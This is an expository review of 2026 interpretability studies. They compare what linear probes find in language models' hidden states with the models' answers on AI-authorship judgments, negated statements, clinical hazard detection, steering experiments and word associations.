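Laubrock related the models' scores on the chats to 34 properties of the texts to find out what the models took as signs of an AI author. Most post-trained models leaned towards "AI" when a message had long words, many nouns and adjectives, and was hard to read. But in this corpus the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary, and the students used more long words. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal. This explanation can't be tested with the data, and OLMo 2 weighted the same properties in the opposite direction after fine-tuning.

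If the errors come from a wrong idea of AI writing, correctly labelled examples should help. Laubrock put 2, 8 or 16 of them in the prompt before the text to be judged. Two examples hardly helped. With 16, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Base and post-trained models gained by similar amounts, so the gap between them remained. On the chats, Gemma 3 4B reached a d′ of +0.48 as a base model but only −0.27 after post-training. The examples evidently corrected part of the mistake, but not the part that post-training had added.

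Post-training also changed how much the models relied on a stated base rate. Laubrock added a sentence saying that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts in the study were by an AI. The odds of an AI author are 1 to 4 at 20 per cent and 4 to 1 at 80 per cent, a sixteenfold difference. An ideal observer who took the statement at face value would raise every text's score by ln 16 = 2.77 when the stated share went from 20 to 80 per cent. The base models raised their scores by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, while five of the six post-trained models overshot, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the overshoot arose because post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence gave the human share first.

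### Could it all be a misplaced threshold?

A model may answer nearly every question the same way because of where its threshold for choosing an answer lies. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case in which the threshold explains most of the failure. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" to all of them, although a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

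Most of that information had reached the output. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.89, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the least convincing conclusion got a "YES". Villuri and colleagues shifted the threshold by a single number, fitted on other arguments, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect and mostly preserved the ranking of the arguments by score. The base version of this model already had the offset towards "YES", so post-training did not create it.

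This explanation doesn't fit Laubrock's negative values, because moving a threshold doesn't change d′. The 16 examples also had a different effect in Laubrock's study, where they improved the ordering itself. Even the logic task had an exception that no threshold could correct. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 ranked the arguments almost perfectly backwards with one order of the options (AUC 0.03).

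### Encoding and readout

Laubrock adapts the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to describe where such a judgment goes wrong. In that model, a judge can't observe the fact in question and has to rely on cues, some of which are valid, as a doctor relies on symptoms to identify a disease. A judgment may be poor because the cues are poor or because the judge uses good cues badly. In a language model, researchers can inspect the hidden states between the cues and the answer, which lets them separate two stages. The network first encodes cues from the text in those states and then reads the states out into an answer.

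If post-training mainly changes the readout, a probe trained on the base model's states for the text should still work after post-training. Such probes did still work, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the networks. The small loss on the text is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the probes on the news and textbook texts were at the highest d′ the test allows, where small losses don't show. On the chats, where the probes were below that maximum, the largest loss was only 0.16.

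Probes can't show what causes a change in the answers, so Laubrock also used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another and passes the hidden states between them unchanged. The versions can be joined this way because both started from the same pretrained weights. If post-training had altered only the final steps towards an answer, the upper layers would determine how well the stitched model judged.

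On the textbook summaries, Apertus's d′ fell from +0.43 in the base model to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model reached +0.59. The opposite hybrid, with the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, had a d′ of −0.50. In OLMo 2, taking only the first 6 layers from the fine-tuned model was enough to produce the full loss.

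Both Apertus hybrids fall outside the range between the two models they came from, which suggests that stitching has effects of its own. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models and tested them on simple factual statements, which both original versions judged about equally well. The hybrids performed similarly to the originals. But performance on these statements was far from chance, and small disturbances matter less there than near chance. Laubrock didn't test a near-chance judgment that post-training had left unchanged, which would have been a better control.

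Laubrock then used activation patching and found which part of the prompt carried the change. This involved running both versions on the same prompt and copying hidden states from one to the other at chosen positions. A token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The text comes before the question in Laubrock's prompt, so information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after it: the question, the word "Antwort:" (answer) and the last position.

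At layer 16 of 32, copying the states of the text from base Apertus into the fine-tuned model left its d′ near zero (−0.11). Copying the states after the text instead raised it to +0.41, almost the base model's level. Copying the fine-tuned model's states after the text into the base model lowered the base model's d′ from +0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

The text's states could still contribute to the change despite the result at layer 16, because information from the text has already reached the later positions in the layers below. When Laubrock repeated the patching across layers, the text's states in Apertus carried between about a fifth and two thirds of the change up to layer 12, depending on layer and direction, whereas those in OLMo 2 carried none. "Changed readout" therefore describes OLMo 2 well for this judgment, and Apertus less well.

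Laubrock also tried steering at the last position. In six of 17 authorship tests, moving the state from the average human text towards the average AI text changed the answer more than control directions did, and each time it pushed the answer towards "human". *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) found similar reversals, in which a direction that detects a concept well promotes its opposite when added to the hidden states. But Laubrock's test adds little new evidence because the answer comes from that same last state, so moving from one class average to the other mostly reproduces the existing difference in scores.

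### Negated statements

Nobody outside the project can check the authorship results, because Laubrock can't share the texts. The newspaper articles are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students have not consented to publication. Laubrock therefore repeated the main analyses on 748 public pairs of negated statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. The models had to answer "True" or "False".

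This time post-training helped. The highest d′ that the test can register is 4.54, and the probes on the last position reached it in all six base models. The answers of two base models made poor use of this information, and supervised fine-tuning largely or completely repaired them:

| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Answer, fine-tuned | Answer, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
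| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The two Gemma 3 models also improved, from 0.06 to 3.46 and from 1.97 to 4.54, but their base versions put less than a third of their probability on the answer words. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged every pair correctly, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse with post-training.

A second probe may help explain why a base model would rank negated statements backwards. Laubrock trained it on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it sorted them backwards (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43), much as earlier truth probes had failed on negation. The direction it had learned seems to encode whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A model whose answers followed this direction would call "Bokaro is not in China" false because Bokaro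 and China don't match. Laubrock did not test whether the answers followed it statement by statement. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe sorted the negated statements correctly in both models.

Stitching showed that this repair happens in the middle layers, roughly 9 to 16. By about halfway up the network, the positions after the statement carried the repair, as with authorship. In lower layers, the two models differed. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent of the repair, even though all the layers above were the base model's. So fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the change doesn't depend on the model seeing the question first.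 In Apertus, copying the same states never transferred more than 23 per cent.

Post-training changed little for non-negated statements about miscellaneous facts. The base models' answers were already close to the probes on these statements (1.79 against 2.15 in OLMo 2), so there was less information for training to use that the answers did not already use.

Results were less clear for a third judgment, in which Laubrock asked whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from paid writers who had never stayed there. Probes separated the two well, with a d′ of about 2.5 to 3.0, but none of the models' answers exceeded 0.86. The base models mostly judged positive reviews to be genuine. Post-training removed much of this bias in every model except OLMo 3, but some of the models then judged better and others worse.

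### Training a model to read the cues

Differences in the training data may explain why post-training repairs one judgment and harms another. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A sample of Apertus's data showed a similar pattern. This suggests that a judgment improves when the training data contain examples of it. However, a keyword search can miss examples, and two data sets are not enough to establish the cause.

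Laubrock tested the idea by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model in five ways. Every version trained on the same 20,000 conversations from the model's original fine-tuning data. Four of them also received 1,994 short judgments of German news texts. In one, these said correctly whether a human or an AI had written the text. In another, the labels followed a stereotype, with the more formal half of the texts marked "KI" whoever had written them. A third had random labels. The fourth asked whether the text was about politics, business or society, so the model practised a yes-or-no judgment unrelated to authorship. Laubrock ran each version three times with different random seeds. The table shows the average d′ of the answers when the models then judged authorship:

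| Test texts | No judgments | Correct labels | Stereotype labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the training source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on about 2,000 correct labels raised answers from chance to good on the newspaper segments, even though a different AI had written those. It also worked on the textbook summaries, a different genre, but it pushed answers on the chats below chance. Training on random labels or on another judgment had no comparable effect, so the gain came from the information in the correct labels. Random labels are the better baseline because the models that saw no authorship judgments never properly learned to reply with the two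 answer words.

Probes trained separately on each fine-tuned model did about as well on the chats as probes on the base model, with a d′ of 1.32 after training on correct labels compared with 1.42 in the base model. The fine-tuned models therefore still contained the information, even though their answers moved in the wrong direction.

Laubrock proposes that training taught the model to answer from the features that distinguish AI news from human news, and that some of these features indicate the opposite in chats. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's representations of news texts, before any fine-tuning, and applied it to the 300 chat messages. The probe's scores correlated strongly with the answers of models trained on correct labels (0.68) and hardly at all with those of models trained on random labels (0.04). Classifiers that used only the words or letter sequences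 of the same news texts predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. Fine-tuning seems to have connected the answer to features that the base model already encoded and that went beyond word counts.

This shows that a small amount of training can set the direction of a readout, but it doesn't explain why the official post-training harmed authorship judgments. The official fine-tuned OLMo 2 scored about −0.5 on the newspaper and textbook texts. The version without added judgments should have shown the same decline, but it stayed close to the base model. Laubrock trained it on only 2 per cent of the official training conversations and used a lighter method that leaves most weights fixed.

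### Does a model that passes the probe test represent authorship?

The word "represented" in Laubrock's title is stronger than the authorship evidence supports. A classifier that only counts words reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, better than the median probe, and was nearly perfect on the other two corpora. A probe on the average of the input vectors, before the first layer processes them, reached 1.48 on the chats. The probes could therefore succeed even if the networks had worked out nothing about authorship. Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem with conclusions that models wrote themselves. Ten surface features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as the hidden states did.

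The probes also transferred poorly between corpora. In the Gemma 3 models, probes trained on the news sorted the chats the wrong way round, with a median d′ of −0.46. Probes trained on the chats worked on the news, but only weakly. If the models had a state that tracked who wrote a text, a probe that found it should work on both corpora. In Yetman's terms, the hidden states carry information about authorship, but these results don't show that the models use it in a way that holds across genres. A safer conclusion is that the hidden states encode features of style, some of which go with AI authorship in one kind of text and with human authorship in another.

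A model that scores below chance on the chats may be applying a single rule to every text, such as that formal writing comes from an AI, which happens to be wrong for these messages. It would then read the cues "the wrong way" without ever having a correct verdict to reverse. Laubrock acknowledges this possibility. Negation is a better example of information that a model has and fails to use, because a model can't work out which country a city is in by counting words.

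None of the six models has more than 12 billion parameters, and more capable ones may behave differently. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 generated ones. Average accuracy was 52.0 per cent for two models from 2023 and early 2024 and 93.7 per cent for eight from 2026. But most of the generated texts were 150 to 300 words long, and short messages that imitate a group chat are probably harder to judge. In a pilot test, Laubrock gave the chat messages to four commercial models, including the two that had written the AI messages. None identified more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI-written. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14 per cent of its own, yet its confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC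 of 0.20 to 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Five causes of a poor judgment

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both missed nearly all the AI messages, but for different reasons. With a probe, a text classifier and graded scores, one can distinguish five possible causes:

- The text contains no valid cues. In that case no classifier beats chance on new texts, whatever it has access to. None of Laubrock's corpora was like this.
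- The cues are there, but the network doesn't encode what the judgment needs. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether an ant would end up at a given point after four to six moves on a grid. Adding up the moves settles the question, but a probe on the hidden states had an AUC of only 0.58.
- The network encodes the cues, but the answer doesn't draw on them. The probe then does well while the answer's d′ is near zero, as with OLMo 2 on the hotel reviews (2.79 against 0.17 after post-training).
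- The answer draws on the cues the wrong way round, and d′ is clearly negative. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings fit this pattern, although nobody can probe its hidden states to see what it encodes.
- The scores put the cases in a good order, but the criterion is in the wrong place. This is the likely explanation for Claude Opus 4.6, and moving the threshold would help only here.

A model can have more than one of these problems at once. For example, the Apertus base model ranked negated statements backwards and also answered "False" to nearly all of them. A d′ near zero is ambiguous, because a model can perform at chance either when its answers depend on some cues in the right direction and others in the wrong direction, or when they don't depend on the cues at all. Distinguishing these cases requires checking which properties of the text change the score, as in Laubrock's analysis of the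 chat messages.

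## Judging whether a clinical case is hazardous

A patient may be harmed if a model represents a medical emergency internally but its answer doesn't mention it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 98.2 per cent, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first to get a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 points, and they tried four ways of closing it.

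### The cases and the answers

A physician wrote 200 of the study's 400 cases, including 132 that contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction, a dangerous drug combination or a child's overdose. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 were hazardous. Three physicians labelled every case.

The prompt told the model that a care coordinator had passed on a patient's message, and asked whether the message contained a hazard and what to do. The model answered in free text, and a program counted the answer as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

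This program missed many valid warnings. Because the model was replying to a coordinator, it often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which were not on the program's list. With a refined list, detected hazards rose from 65 to 105 out of 144, or 72.9 per cent. About half of the 79 original misses therefore seem to be scoring errors. For Steerling-8B, the second model in the study, the refined list added 11 detections but also 7 false alarms. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the refined list cuts the gap to 25 points, but they still use 53 as their headline figure.

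### Why the subtraction doesn't work

An AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while a detection rate describes performance at one. Suppose a judge's scores for hazardous and benign cases follow normal curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.982. If the judge sets a threshold that only one benign case in 1,000 exceeds, it will catch about 45 per cent of the hazards. Subtracting this detection rate from the AUROC would give a 53-point gap between the judge's knowledge and its answers, even though its answers follow its scores exactly.

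A strict threshold can't explain Qwen's misses, however, because Qwen also raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases (15.6 per cent). At that false-alarm rate, the idealised judge would catch about 97 per cent of the hazards, so the model's answers were worse than the probe. From the paper's figures, the probe classified 96.25 per cent of the cases correctly and the model, with the original scoring, 70.25 per cent, a gap of 26 points. Calling every case benign would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

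A fuller comparison also needs a graded score from the model, so that we can calculate an AUROC for its answers. Basu and colleagues did not collect one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for emergency triage. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The probabilities give a curve of detection rates against false-alarm rates as the probability threshold varies, and each set of recommendations gives a single point to compare with that curve.

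An earlier test found that the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught only about 48 per cent of emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10 per cent of other cases. The probabilities stated by GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and by the other models tested had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Much of the service's shortfall comes from a threshold that strongly favours avoiding unnecessary referrals. But even at the same false-alarm rate, using GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the service's exact configuration, so the cause of the remaining shortfall is unknown.

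A gap can also be counted case by case. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items about cancer care, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. This comparison uses written reasoning rather than hidden states, but it compares the reasoning and the decision on the same case.

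### What the clinical probe may have read

The probe may owe part of its score to recognising where each case came from. Two thirds of the physician-written cases were hazardous, compared with 6 per cent of the Medicaid messages. A classifier that called every physician-written case hazardous and every Medicaid message safe would be right 80 per cent of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83. It would beat the model's answers without any medical knowledge. Measuring the probe's AUROC within each source would remove this advantage, but Basu and colleagues don't report it.

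They also don't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words. Their results suggest that such a classifier would do well, because even at the lowest layer, before the network has done much processing, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 382 of the 400 cases correctly. At layer 23, the best layer, it got 385 right. The hidden states carry information that distinguishes the two groups of cases, but there is little evidence that the network turned this information into a judgment about danger.

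Mixing the two sources also overstates how well the model's answers separate hazardous from benign cases. Among the physician-written cases, by the original scoring, the model warned of a hazard in 47 per cent of the hazardous cases and 32 per cent of the benign ones, so it hardly distinguished them. A fair comparison would therefore test the probe, a word-based classifier and graded answers on the same source, with the same measure and a parser that recognises valid warnings.

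### Four attempts at correction

The first attempt used Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. In one, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. In the other two, they subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the difference at layer 22 or 23. The layer-22 version is a form of steering because it adds a vector instead of copying a state, though they call it activation patching.

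| Intervention | Model | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features raised | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
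| Random vector, strength 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the physician-written hazards. They may mostly reflect chance, because the model's baseline answers were random samples from its output distribution. If the model had answered each case again, flagging a hazard 36 per cent of the time regardless of the case, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections. The result for random concepts is close to that.

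Raising the autoencoder features to twice their usual level changed no verdicts, and neither did changing random features. Later layers may have compensated, as Basu and colleagues suggest, or the intervention may not have been working properly. To rule out the second explanation, they would have needed to change a feature known to affect the answer.

The layer-23 vector at strength 10 did best. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength, but at strength 5 a random vector corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections, while the layer-23 vector had a net gain of 10. So the layer-23 vector probably had a real effect. But the counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether steering also caused more false alarms on benign ones. If it did, the vector may just have lowered the model's threshold for raising an alarm.

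None of these experiments tested whether the probe's own direction controls the answer. The steering vector instead separated detected hazards from missed ones, and its cosine with the direction from benign to hazardous cases was 0.50. The model had apparently given a valid warning for about half of the "missed" hazards, so the vector may partly encode how the model phrased its advice.

### Detecting and controlling directions

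A direction that a probe finds may have little effect on the answer. Suppose, as a simplification, that the answer depends on the hidden state x only through w · x, its component along a unit vector w. Adding a vector of length α along a detecting direction d, also of unit length, changes that component by

α(w · d) = α cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 0 degrees the whole push affects the answer, at 60 degrees half of it, at 83 degrees about 12 per cent, and at 90 degrees none. A probe could therefore be perfect while steering along its direction did nothing.

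*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured such angles for questions about things that don't exist, like the capital of "Norlandia". Gemma 2 2B made up an answer to about 70 per cent of these questions, although from layer 5 onwards a probe perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the angle between a direction that detects invented entities and a direction meant to produce refusals was 78 to 83 degrees.

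Galeone and colleagues built both directions in this measurement from the vectors that the unembedding step uses for particular words, not from a probe. The detecting direction pointed towards cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "Paris". The controlling direction pointed towards words such as "No" and "cannot" and away from words such as "Yes". The two word lists share "I" and "The", which are on the same side in both, and "It", which is on opposite sides. If the word vectors were otherwise unrelated and equally long, this overlap would give a cosine of 0.11, or an angle of about 84 degrees. The researchers used the same lists for every model, which may explain much of the agreement between models.

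Galeone and colleagues also built a detecting direction directly from the hidden states, by subtracting the average state for real entities from the average for invented ones. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made the model refuse less often. This is better evidence that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that controls refusal, and it agrees with the reversals that Torop and colleagues found. But in 2,304 dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. Even the two detecting directions were about 84 degrees apart, although both separated real from invented entities almost perfectly.

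The angle also doesn't predict what a model does or whether steering will work, as Galeone and colleagues stress. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle but refused every question about an invented entity. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the word-based detecting direction cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent, even though it was 83 degrees from the supposed control direction. In a test on only 20 invented entities, the model refused 85 per cent of the time with that direction added, 80 per cent with the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it, and 60 per cent without steering. Testing whether a direction controls a behaviour therefore requires steering along it.

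### Steering a gambling decision

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) examines the distinction between open and settled losses in behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fallen share they haven't sold, than after a settled one. This is called the realization effect. The language models in the study didn't reproduce it reliably, and they bet more after larger settled losses.

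Walsh and Barkett then computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the average hidden state at layer 18 for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. In 91 per cent of new matched pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction. In the prompts that asked for a bet or an investment, the figure was 81 per cent. They added the direction at the last token of 648 such prompts, at strengths from −50 to +150. The median wager did not change at any strength. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs on a scale of 1 to 1,000. It also rose by 12 francs at −50, where it should have moved the other way.

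The push may have been too weak. Without steering, open and settled versions of the betting prompts differed by 137 along this direction. If the steering strengths are in the same units, only the strongest push exceeded that difference, and only at one token. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether an outcome was open or settled, and a push of +100 raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent. This test used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Still, if steering hardly changes answers about the distinction itself, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that wagers don't depend on the distinction.

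### A case in which steering worked

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models act on what a sender wants from them. Some messages came from people who wanted recognition for something they had made, and others from people who wanted criticism. Both kinds ended with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." A probe at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B told the two apart perfectly on wordings it had not trained on, while a classifier that only counted words was at chance (0.48). The clinical study lacks this control. Yet the model offered unrequested feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition. Kwon's first attempt to steer the model's replies failed, but a different intervention succeeded.

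Adding the difference between the two average hidden states at layer 24 didn't help. Kwon then used the direction that a logistic classifier had learned and moved to layer 30. The share of replies that respected the wish for recognition rose from 65 to 98 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when the prompt included an explicit instruction. A later sweep suggests that the layer mattered, since the share was 67 per cent with steering at layer 24 and 100 per cent at layer 28. The added vector was also large, equal in length to the average hidden state at the layer where it was added. Galeone and colleagues measured late hidden states with a length of about 219 in a smaller Qwen2.5 model. If those in the clinical study were similar, the largest vector added there was less than 5 per cent of their length.

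Kwon is an independent researcher and the study's only author, so others need to replicate the result. The code and test messages are public, and two other people helped check the automatic scoring. The effect was also limited. Only three of the six models gave much unrequested feedback in the first place. In two Qwen models, none of 48 random directions matched the learned one, but the margins were narrow (13 against 14, and 15 against 16, on 24 messages). For another distinction, between wanting support and wanting practical help, probes beat word counts, but steering with the learned direction did no better than steering with random ones.

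It is also unclear what the successful steering changed. In the same two Qwen models, it cut criticism that people had explicitly asked for from 77 to 7 per cent of replies in one and from 80 to 12 per cent in the other, which looks like a general suppression of feedback. Kwon disagrees, because the steering direction was nearly at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But Galeone and colleagues found two directions that were also nearly at right angles, and both detected the same property. Kwon's result therefore shows that the behaviour can be steered, but it is weaker evidence that the steering worked through the model's representation of what the sender wanted.

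### What a failed attempt shows

When steering fails to change an answer, the model may not be using the information for that answer, or the intervention may have used the wrong direction, layer, token or strength. If Kwon had stopped at layer 24, it would have been natural to conclude that the model recognises what people want and ignores it. A failure is more informative when the same intervention reliably changes something else that depends on the information, and when researchers have tried several layers and strengths.

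For the clinical cases, both explanations are still possible, and the probe may also have detected differences in wording that the network never used as signs of danger. A better test would use pairs of messages that differ only in the hazard, such as one drug name. Researchers could copy whole hidden states from the dangerous version into the safe one at each layer and see where this produces a warning.

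Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. This could work even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. But the probe would first have to outperform an ordinary text classifier on messages from a single source.

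## Choosing and producing related words

One answer about word meaning reveals little, so psychologists combine thousands. If people respond to "dog" and "wolf" with many of the same words, the two probably have similar meanings for them. With enough responses, psychologists can map how a person organises words. Researchers can make the same kind of map from the answers of an open-weight language model and compare it with the distances between words in the model's hidden states.

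Many studies of this kind compare models with people instead. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes one by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million "odd-one-out" judgments that people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision made about 1,854 objects. The similarities behind the models' choices closely resembled those behind people's. But this doesn't show that the choices match the models' hidden states, which the developers keep private.

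In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with their hidden states. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4, on 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, over which every other noun appeared as a candidate exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and had to produce five single words. Each cue had 126 of these trials, with random sampling. Each task gave slightly more than 600 usable answers per cue, and the two tasks took over 17.5 million trials in total.

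### From answers to a similarity matrix

Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of four cues (invented numbers):

| Cue | "pet" | "music" | "loud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| cat | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| violin | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| drum | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Every cue gets the answer "loud", so two cues that share it need not be close in meaning. Schiekiera and colleagues reduce the weight of such answers by replacing each count with its positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

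PPMI(cue, answer) = max(0, ln [P(cue, answer) / (P(cue) · P(answer))])

The fraction is how often a cue and an answer occur together, divided by how often they would if the answers didn't depend on the cue. "Loud" makes up 14 of the 40 answers, so each cue would get it 3.5 times by chance. For "dog", the count of 4 becomes ln(4/3.5) = 0.13, and for "cat" and "violin" the count of 2 becomes zero. Doing the same for every cell gives the rows dog (0.54, 0, 0.13), cat (0.83, 0, 0), violin (0, 0.98, 0) and drum (0, 0.29, 0.54).

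The similarity of two cues is the cosine of the angle between their rows, a · b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 if the rows point the same way and 0 if they have no answers in common. For "dog" and "drum", which share only the answer "loud", the reweighting lowers the similarity from 0.46 to 0.21.

The hidden states give a second set of similarities. Researchers take each word's vector at one layer, subtract the average vector of all the words, and compute the same cosines. Without the subtraction, most words would look alike, because a model's hidden states tend to point in similar directions. In this table the hidden-state figures are also invented:

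| Pair | From answers | From hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| violin, drum | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| dog, drum | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| cat, drum | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| dog, violin | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| cat, violin | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the two columns. Here the correlation is 0.97. Because RSA compares only similarities, it can be used even though the answers give three numbers per word and the hidden states give several thousand. Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 of the about 12.5 million pairs that the 5,000 nouns form.

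### How much the answers reveal about one model

Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the hidden states, the correlation with the hidden states was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, a set of fixed word vectors computed from web text and published years before the models existed, reached 0.20. So a model's free associations matched its hidden states no better than FastText did.

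For each model, Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the hidden-state similarities of the other seven. This average matched the model's own similarities better than anything else they compared, with a correlation of 0.74. Much of what forced choice reveals about a model could therefore be shared by these models, such as "dog" being closer to "cat" than to "violin".

To measure what the answers add, the researchers trained a regression to predict hidden-state similarities and tested it on words it had not seen. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, it explained 56.9 per cent of the variance. Adding the model's answers from both tasks raised this to 58.7 per cent, an increase equal to about 4 per cent of the variance the other predictors had left unexplained. Adding only the forced-choice answers raised it by 2.2 percentage points and adding only the free-association answers by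 0.2, so using both was slightly worse than using forced choice alone.

There is therefore fair evidence that the answers show how these models in general organise common nouns, but much less that they show what is distinctive about one model. A researcher studying how similarly a closed model of this kind represents different nouns internally would probably learn more from the hidden states of seven open models than from asking the closed one 1.5 million forced-choice questions.

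Some gains were larger than the average. For example, when the hidden states came from ordinary sentences, the consensus was a weaker predictor, and Gemma 2's answers added 0.159 to R². But skipping the step that subtracts the average vector reduced the mean gain from forced choice from 0.022 to 0.004.

The answers differ a good deal between models. A classifier that saw only a word's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96 per cent of the time. With free association it was right 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many tiny differences are enough to identify a model, so this is consistent with the small gain in R². Some of these differences may come from response habits, such as a preference for words early in the list, which need not reflect how the model represents meaning.

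### Why choosing worked better than free association

Forced choice and free association gave about the same number of answers per cue, but forced choice gave much more information. Each candidate appears only once per cue in forced choice, so the roughly 610 usable answers are all different words. In free association, the models repeated themselves so often that their more than 600 answers to a cue contained only about 22 different words on average, out of about 18,600 that a model used across all cues.

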